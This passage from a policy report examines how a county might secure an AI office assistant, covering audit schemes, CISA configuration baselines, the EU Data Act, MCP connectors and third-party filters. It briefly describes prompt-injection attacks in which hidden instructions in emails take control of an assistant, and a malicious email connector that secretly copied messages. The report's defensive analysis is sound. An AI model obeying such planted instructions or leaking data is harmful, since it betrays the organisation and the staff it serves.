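But certificates can also help newcomers. If a little-known rival says its assistant catches 90 malicious documents in 100, the county has no reason to believe the claim, but it might if an independent laboratory confirmed it. A newcomer with no reputation gains more from such a result than an incumbent that the county has trusted for ten years.

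Certification helps a newcomer compete with an incumbent only if it measures something the newcomer does better. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the newcomer pays more per customer than the incumbent for the same certificate. If it had a published detection rate, it could show the county why switching is worth the trouble. Behavioural tests would therefore weaken the selection effect more than management audits would, even if both cost the same.

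### How to build a better audit

Four defects recur in these cases: the vendor chooses and pays the examiner, the examiner sees too little, nobody tests how the product behaves, and the certificate stays valid after the product has changed. The main proposals differ in which of these defects they would fix.

| Proposal | Examiner's pay | Access | Behavioural tests | Renewal after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
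| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Yes | At the higher levels |
| Assigned auditors with pooled fees | Yes | No | Only if the audit includes them | No |
| Certification tied to insurance | Partly | Partly | Yes | Through regular retesting |
| Machine-readable model cards (The Regulatory Review) | No | No | No | Yes |

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks that can detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers generally, and the next level soon for the most advanced. They also want safeguards for auditors' independence, such as disclosure of financial ties.

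Deep access would have addressed the problem with GCC High, where even the assessors Microsoft hired reportedly could not get enough information. The framework is less useful for a county choosing an AI office assistant. An audit of the developer could confirm that it trains its model carefully, but would not cover the platform's filters or the county's own permissions, which the assistant also depends on.

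The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

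An AI certification scheme could copy this. Vendors would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their sales, which would also ease the burden on small ones. The fund would assign the examiners, and a second laboratory would repeat some of their attacks. Repeating the work is harder with AI because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The two laboratories would have to compare success rates over many attacks. Regulators also have no agreed equivalent of a legal emissions limit.

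Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to want an accurate audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, promotes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links it to insurance against agent failures. The standard requires outside testers to attack the agent at least once a quarter. An insurer that certified an agent that leaked data would have to pay for the leaks, which TRUSTe never did. But the company also earns more when more vendors buy certificates, and an insurer can limit its losses by excluding the worst leaks from the policy.

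The Regulatory Review proposes keeping the hospital model card but making it machine-readable, with a new version each time the model changes. A hospital's software could then raise an alert whenever a vendor updated its sepsis model. This would be an easy way to keep the card up to date, although the hospital would still rely on the vendor's own figures.

Records of what a system did can show things that a vendor's documents leave out. Nonalgorithmic describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the share to 84%. From these figures a buyer can see how much the result depends on the clinicians, and what might happen to patients if a hospital or an insurer cut the review to save money.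 The difference is not simply an error rate, because human review was part of the design.

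## Can reference architectures and easier switching strengthen the controls in use?

A certificate gives a buyer information about a product, but it doesn't change the product's settings or help the buyer switch vendors. Reference architectures deal with the settings, so they can help a county that will keep its current vendor for years. Rules and technical standards that make switching cheaper help a county that might switch, or that wants its vendor to believe it might.

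### CISA's settings for Microsoft 365

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks, publishes lists of secure settings, called baselines, for common office software. In December 2024, CISA's *BOD 25-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to apply the baselines for Microsoft 365. CISA said that badly configured cloud services had recently led to break-ins.

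One rule in CISA's baseline for Microsoft's login system reads "User consent to applications SHALL be restricted." It guards against an attack in which an employee clicks "accept" and unknowingly gives a malicious app access to a mailbox. CISA gives the reason for each rule, the date it last changed, any extra licence it requires, and instructions for the administrator. The instructions can be exact. For example, to limit an app's password to 180 days, the administrator has to enter 181, because Microsoft's system accepts only lifetimes below the number entered.

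Agencies must follow rules that say "shall", while rules that say "should" are recommendations. CISA's free program, *ScubaGear*, checks both by reading the settings from Microsoft's systems, comparing them with the baselines and writing a report. Green means that a setting passed, red that a required one failed, and yellow that a recommended one failed. Grey marks settings that the program cannot read, so a person has to check them. Agencies can let CISA run the program and collect the results, automate the reporting themselves, or upload a report every quarter.

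Agencies had to list their Microsoft 365 accounts by 21 February 2025, install the checking program by 25 April and apply the required settings by 20 June. An agency must apply the settings to a new account before authorising its use. By contrast, agencies had already deployed GCC High when FedRAMP began asking questions.

An agency can still skip a required setting if a responsible official accepts the risk and explains why. The setting then appears in the report as "omitted". Some flexibility is necessary, since a rule might break an old payroll system. But CISA also says agencies don't have to buy a more expensive licence to comply. Blocking logins that Microsoft rates as high-risk, for instance, requires a premium licence. An agency without one can use another company's equivalent, or it can record a deviation and comply with the directive without having the protection.

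The directive required CISA to report on agencies' progress to senior officials within a year, but not to publish the report. There seem to be no public figures on how many agencies comply or whether they have had fewer break-ins.

Western Australia's auditor general examined seven agencies and found weak Microsoft 365 settings that had led to compromised accounts and data breaches, according to Computer Weekly's *WA auditor general flags weak Microsoft 365 security controls across state entities*. The audit supports the case for better configuration, though it doesn't show that CISA's particular settings would have prevented those breaches.

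### Do the baselines cover AI assistants?

At least one AI assistant has its own baseline. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Google Workspace Gemini 1.0.1 Checklist Revisions* (2026) records a CISA baseline, dated 27 July 2026, for Gemini in Google's office software. The supporting tools are less mature than Microsoft's. CISA's *SCuBA security baseline assessment tool* calls the program that checks Google's settings an early "alpha" version whose results could be wrong.

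It is less clear whether agencies must apply the Gemini settings. The directive covered only Microsoft 365 at first, and CISA expected to add Google's office software in 2025. *Understanding CISA BOD 25-01 DMARC Requirements for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace*, by the email security company dmarcian, treats both products as covered, but this doesn't establish that the Gemini settings are compulsory.

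The Microsoft products in CISA's guidance include the login system, email, file storage, Teams and Power Platform, but not Copilot. CISA notes that Power Platform includes a tool for building chatbots. Copilot benefits indirectly because it relies on the same logins and files as the rest of the suite.

CISA's baseline leaves out Microsoft's risk-based protection for logins that belong to software rather than to employees, because it requires a non-standard licence, although CISA urges agencies to consider it. The omission matters a great deal for AI agents, since an agent that works without supervision may use one of these logins. CISA warns that they carry many of the same risks as human ones. As with the mailbox logs that only the State Department had, the vendor's pricing influences which controls become normal.

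Other governments have begun to fill the gap for Copilot. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber agency, publishes a blueprint for configuring Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has written a Copilot configuration guide that follows this blueprint for sensitive and regulated customers in Australia and New Zealand.

NIST is working at a more general level. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue of security measures and adapts them to a particular use. In January 2026 NIST published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. Administrators can't configure a product from an outline, and even with a finished overlay they would need something like CISA's instructions to translate "limit the agent's access" into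 that product's settings.

Guidance on AI agents was also at an early stage in 2026. In January, NIST's AI centre asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as hidden malicious instructions, and in February another part of NIST asked how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary and leaves the exact settings to each organisation.

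### A baseline for the county's assistant

The county with 5,000 office staff could combine CISA's existing rules with rules for the assistant itself. The table gives one possible baseline. The county can apply the last four rows only if the vendor offers those settings.

| Setting | What it protects against | What it costs users | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot freely connect new apps to their email and files | A malicious app reads a mailbox | A wait while an administrator approves a useful app | CISA requires it |
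| Staff log in with a security key or another method that resists phishing | A thief with a stolen password uses the assistant to search for secrets | Setting up the key, and trouble when they lose it | CISA requires it |
| Login records go to security staff | An intruder goes unnoticed | Little, though the county pays for storage and analysts | CISA requires it |
| The assistant's search skips sensitive sites | The assistant reveals a forgotten salary folder | Payroll staff get less help with their own files | Microsoft offers it |
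| An administrator regularly checks which agents read which sites | A forgotten agent keeps reading confidential files | Some agents stop working until their owners justify them | Microsoft offers the report |
| The product checks emails and documents for hidden instructions | An attacker's email takes control of the assistant | The assistant refuses some harmless documents | Added for this example |
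| The assistant asks before sending anything outside the county | Private data leaves by mistake or through an attack | An extra click for each message | Added for this example |
| The assistant cannot search the web while using confidential files | Search terms carry private details to outsiders | Less current answers | Added for this example |
| The system records prompts, files opened and actions for a year | Investigators cannot reconstruct a leak | Less privacy for staff | Added for this example |

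Some of these settings only partly solve the problem. Hiding the salary folder from the assistant does not change who may open it, so an employee with the address can still read the file. The county should also correct the permissions, but that may take months across thousands of folders, while hiding the worst ones takes an afternoon.

The burden on users becomes serious with approvals. If each employee sends ten emails a day through the assistant and each approval takes five seconds, approvals take about 69 hours of county staff time every day. Staff who click "yes" that often will soon stop reading what they approve. If only one email in five goes outside the county, requiring approval just for those takes about 14 hours a day, and staff will probably give each one more attention.

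Keeping conversation records longer helps an investigator who discovers a leak late, but it also gives an intruder more to steal. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, Gemini saves the conversations of staff with work accounts for 18 months by default. An administrator can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn the history off.

The county can start with the first three rows, because CISA's baselines and its Microsoft checking program are free for anyone to use. CISA recommends first running new login rules in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. An administrator can then find a forgotten device, such as an old scanner, before the rules block it.

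In the invented example at the start of this report, the county missed 15 malicious documents in 100 because it kept the factory settings. A good baseline could prevent those misses, but it would not catch the additional documents that a better product would have caught.

### Do shared settings freeze mistakes in place?

Official security advice has been wrong before. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months. CISA now forbids the practice in its Microsoft 365 baseline, citing guidance from NIST, the White House budget office and Microsoft that it makes accounts less secure. If a mandatory baseline had included the old advice, every organisation it covered would have had to follow it.

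CISA tries to prevent this by updating its rules and by dropping any baseline that has gone a year without an update. Agencies therefore don't have to follow stale advice, but their duty to follow a baseline also lapses if CISA lacks the staff to update it. SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million* reports that the Trump administration proposed the cut for fiscal year 2027. The administration said it wanted CISA to focus on protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure, so the baselines might survive even a large cut.

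The vendor can also make a rule obsolete by changing its product. CISA lists eight rules that it removed from its Microsoft baselines between May 2024 and August 2025. In five cases, Microsoft had withdrawn the setting or taken control of it. Two more rules had required premium logging, which became unnecessary once Microsoft moved the extra events into its standard service. The eighth was a step that nobody could audit as a setting.

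Some of these changes improved security for everyone. For example, Microsoft stopped letting the owners of staff groups approve apps, so administrators no longer have to forbid it themselves. But Microsoft also removed an option that limited guest access to the email address that received the invitation. CISA had to delete its rule requiring that option, because a baseline cannot require a setting that the vendor no longer offers.

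Large vendors also help write the baselines. CISA adapted parts of its login baseline from Microsoft's own documents and developed the Google baselines "in close collaboration with Google". This is hard to avoid, since nobody outside Google knows its products as well, but a baseline written this way may favour what the vendor already does well or wants to sell. CISA partly guards against this by accepting other companies' products where a rule would otherwise need a premium Microsoft licence. *Make security simpler* (Stone and Kudlicki, 2026), which introduced a security checklist for Google Cloud, was written by Google employees. A vendor writing alone has no reason to include competitors' products, so a buyer should not expect such a list to recommend a competitor's filter.

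A baseline can strengthen the incumbent even if its contents are fair. Microsoft 365 had a finished baseline and a working tool for checking compliance before Google's office suite did, and a small newcomer may never get either. A cautious purchasing officer could reasonably stay with Microsoft for that reason. Writing the first baseline for the most widely used product still protects the most people, so it is better to keep that order and write the next baselines quickly.

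Shared settings also mean that one flaw can affect everyone who uses them. Suppose each of 100 counties configures its own assistant, and each has a separate 5% chance of a serious leak in a year. On average, five counties have a leak each year. Now suppose they all adopt a baseline that cuts the chance to 2%, but any leak comes from a flaw that affects every county. The average falls to two, but in one year out of 50 all 100 counties have a leak. Most counties should accept that, though a state government that has to help all of them at once might hesitate. Trying each new version in a few counties first would reduce the danger.

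### The EU's right to switch

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider or to their own computers. It generally covers software rented over the internet, so a European county's office suite and AI assistant should qualify.

The customer has to give at most two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running securely. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge what the switch costs it, and from then on it may not charge for the switch. It can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early if it disclosed the penalty before the customer signed.

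The law lets a customer take the data it put in and the data the service produced for it, but not the vendor's trade secrets. Its preamble also includes security settings and access rights among the digital assets that a customer may move. That could be very useful to a county switching AI assistants after spending a year correcting its permissions, since it would not want to start again. A rival's product may apply the same permissions differently, though, so somebody still has to test them after the move.

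The law abolishes transfer fees, but they are probably a small part of what keeps an office customer from switching. If each of the county's 5,000 employees has 10 gigabytes of data, moving it at nine cents per gigabyte, a typical cloud list price, costs $4,500. The law does not remove the cost of retraining, which is $400,000 if every employee needs two hours at $40 an hour.

It is too early to measure the Data Act's effect on switching. The British competition authority's investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had begun waiving transfer fees for departing customers in early 2024, so the waivers had not caused large numbers to leave. But many customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, and the figure covers rented computing power, not office software.

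Easier switching can help even customers who never switch. When American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free telephone numbers in 1993, AT&T lowered its margins on toll-free service, according to a 2007 study by the economist Brian Viard. AT&T's customers could see the price on their bills, but an AI vendor's customers would find it much harder to see whether the vendor had improved its filters. The same pressure might therefore lower the price of AI assistants before it made them safer.

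AI may also lower switching costs by making software cheaper to rewrite, though Klotz doubts it will lower them as much as many investors believe. By common estimates, operation and maintenance make up 60% to 80% of a business application's lifetime cost, and faster coding reduces only the rest. A company that replaces a vendor's software with its own AI-written version also becomes dependent on the AI's supplier.

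### Common interfaces

A common interface lets products from different companies exchange requests in the same format. Many AI developers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes try a rival's model by changing an address and a password. The best-known standard for how an assistant finds and uses outside tools, such as a calendar or a permit database, is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year.

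Suppose the county has connected its assistant to 40 internal systems. If each connection works only with the current vendor's product, the county must build 40 new ones to switch vendors. If the connections all use MCP, most should work with any assistant that supports it.

These standards let requests work across platforms but don't transfer safeguards. A county that moved a chatbot from Microsoft's platform to Google's could keep the same interface but lose its default content filters, because Google leaves most of its filters off by default. The chatbot would still work, so nobody would see an error. Approval steps may also change, because the MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse an assistant's use of a tool but leaves the design of that step to each product. A baseline is therefore especially useful to a buyer who switches, because it lists the protections to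 restore before anyone uses the new system.

Easier connections also make it easier to connect harmful software. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a free connector that let AI assistants send email. After 15 harmless versions, its developer had added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. A county that let staff install connectors without approval could have leaked email this way even if every setting in its office suite was correct. The rule against connecting unapproved apps should also cover these connectors.

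### Filters and logs from another vendor

An organisation can also buy some safeguards separately from the model. One example is an AI gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's applications and the models they use. It can filter requests and answers, limit which tools an agent may call, and keep a log. The gateway and its rules and records stay in place when the organisation changes models, which makes switching easier and prevents filters from being lost unnoticed.

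A second filter is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two filters miss shares m₁ and m₂ of malicious documents and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

m₁·m₂

The incumbent's filter, with every protection on, misses 15 documents in 100. Adding a second filter that misses 10 in 100 would reduce that to 1.5 if their mistakes were independent, but if both filters miss the same 10 documents, all 10 still get through. If each filter also wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, the two together may flag nearly 2%. The county would have to test the pair on the same documents, because it can't tell from their separate scores how much their mistakes overlap.

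Another vendor's layer can also fail by itself. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An AI gateway that breaks either stops every application behind it or lets requests through unfiltered, and the buyer should know in advance which will happen. The gateway also holds passwords for the models and can read every prompt, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

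A separate layer may also come from an established security company. Check Point, which has sold firewalls since the 1990s, agreed in 2025 to buy Lakera, whose detector did well against hidden instructions but raised many false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, bought Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard. A county that adds an independent filter could therefore end up renewing the contract with its existing firewall supplier. The filter would still reduce the county's dependence on its office-software vendor somewhat, and the larger company may support it better.

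The county usually cannot put a gateway inside a finished office assistant, but it can scan incoming email for hidden instructions before delivery, as many organisations already do for viruses. It can also send a copy of the assistant's logs to a separate company. This adds much less risk than a filter because the assistant keeps working if the log store fails. The records also remain available after the county changes vendors. But the store can hold only what the assistant records, so if the vendor does not log which files the assistant opened, the outside company cannot supply that information later.
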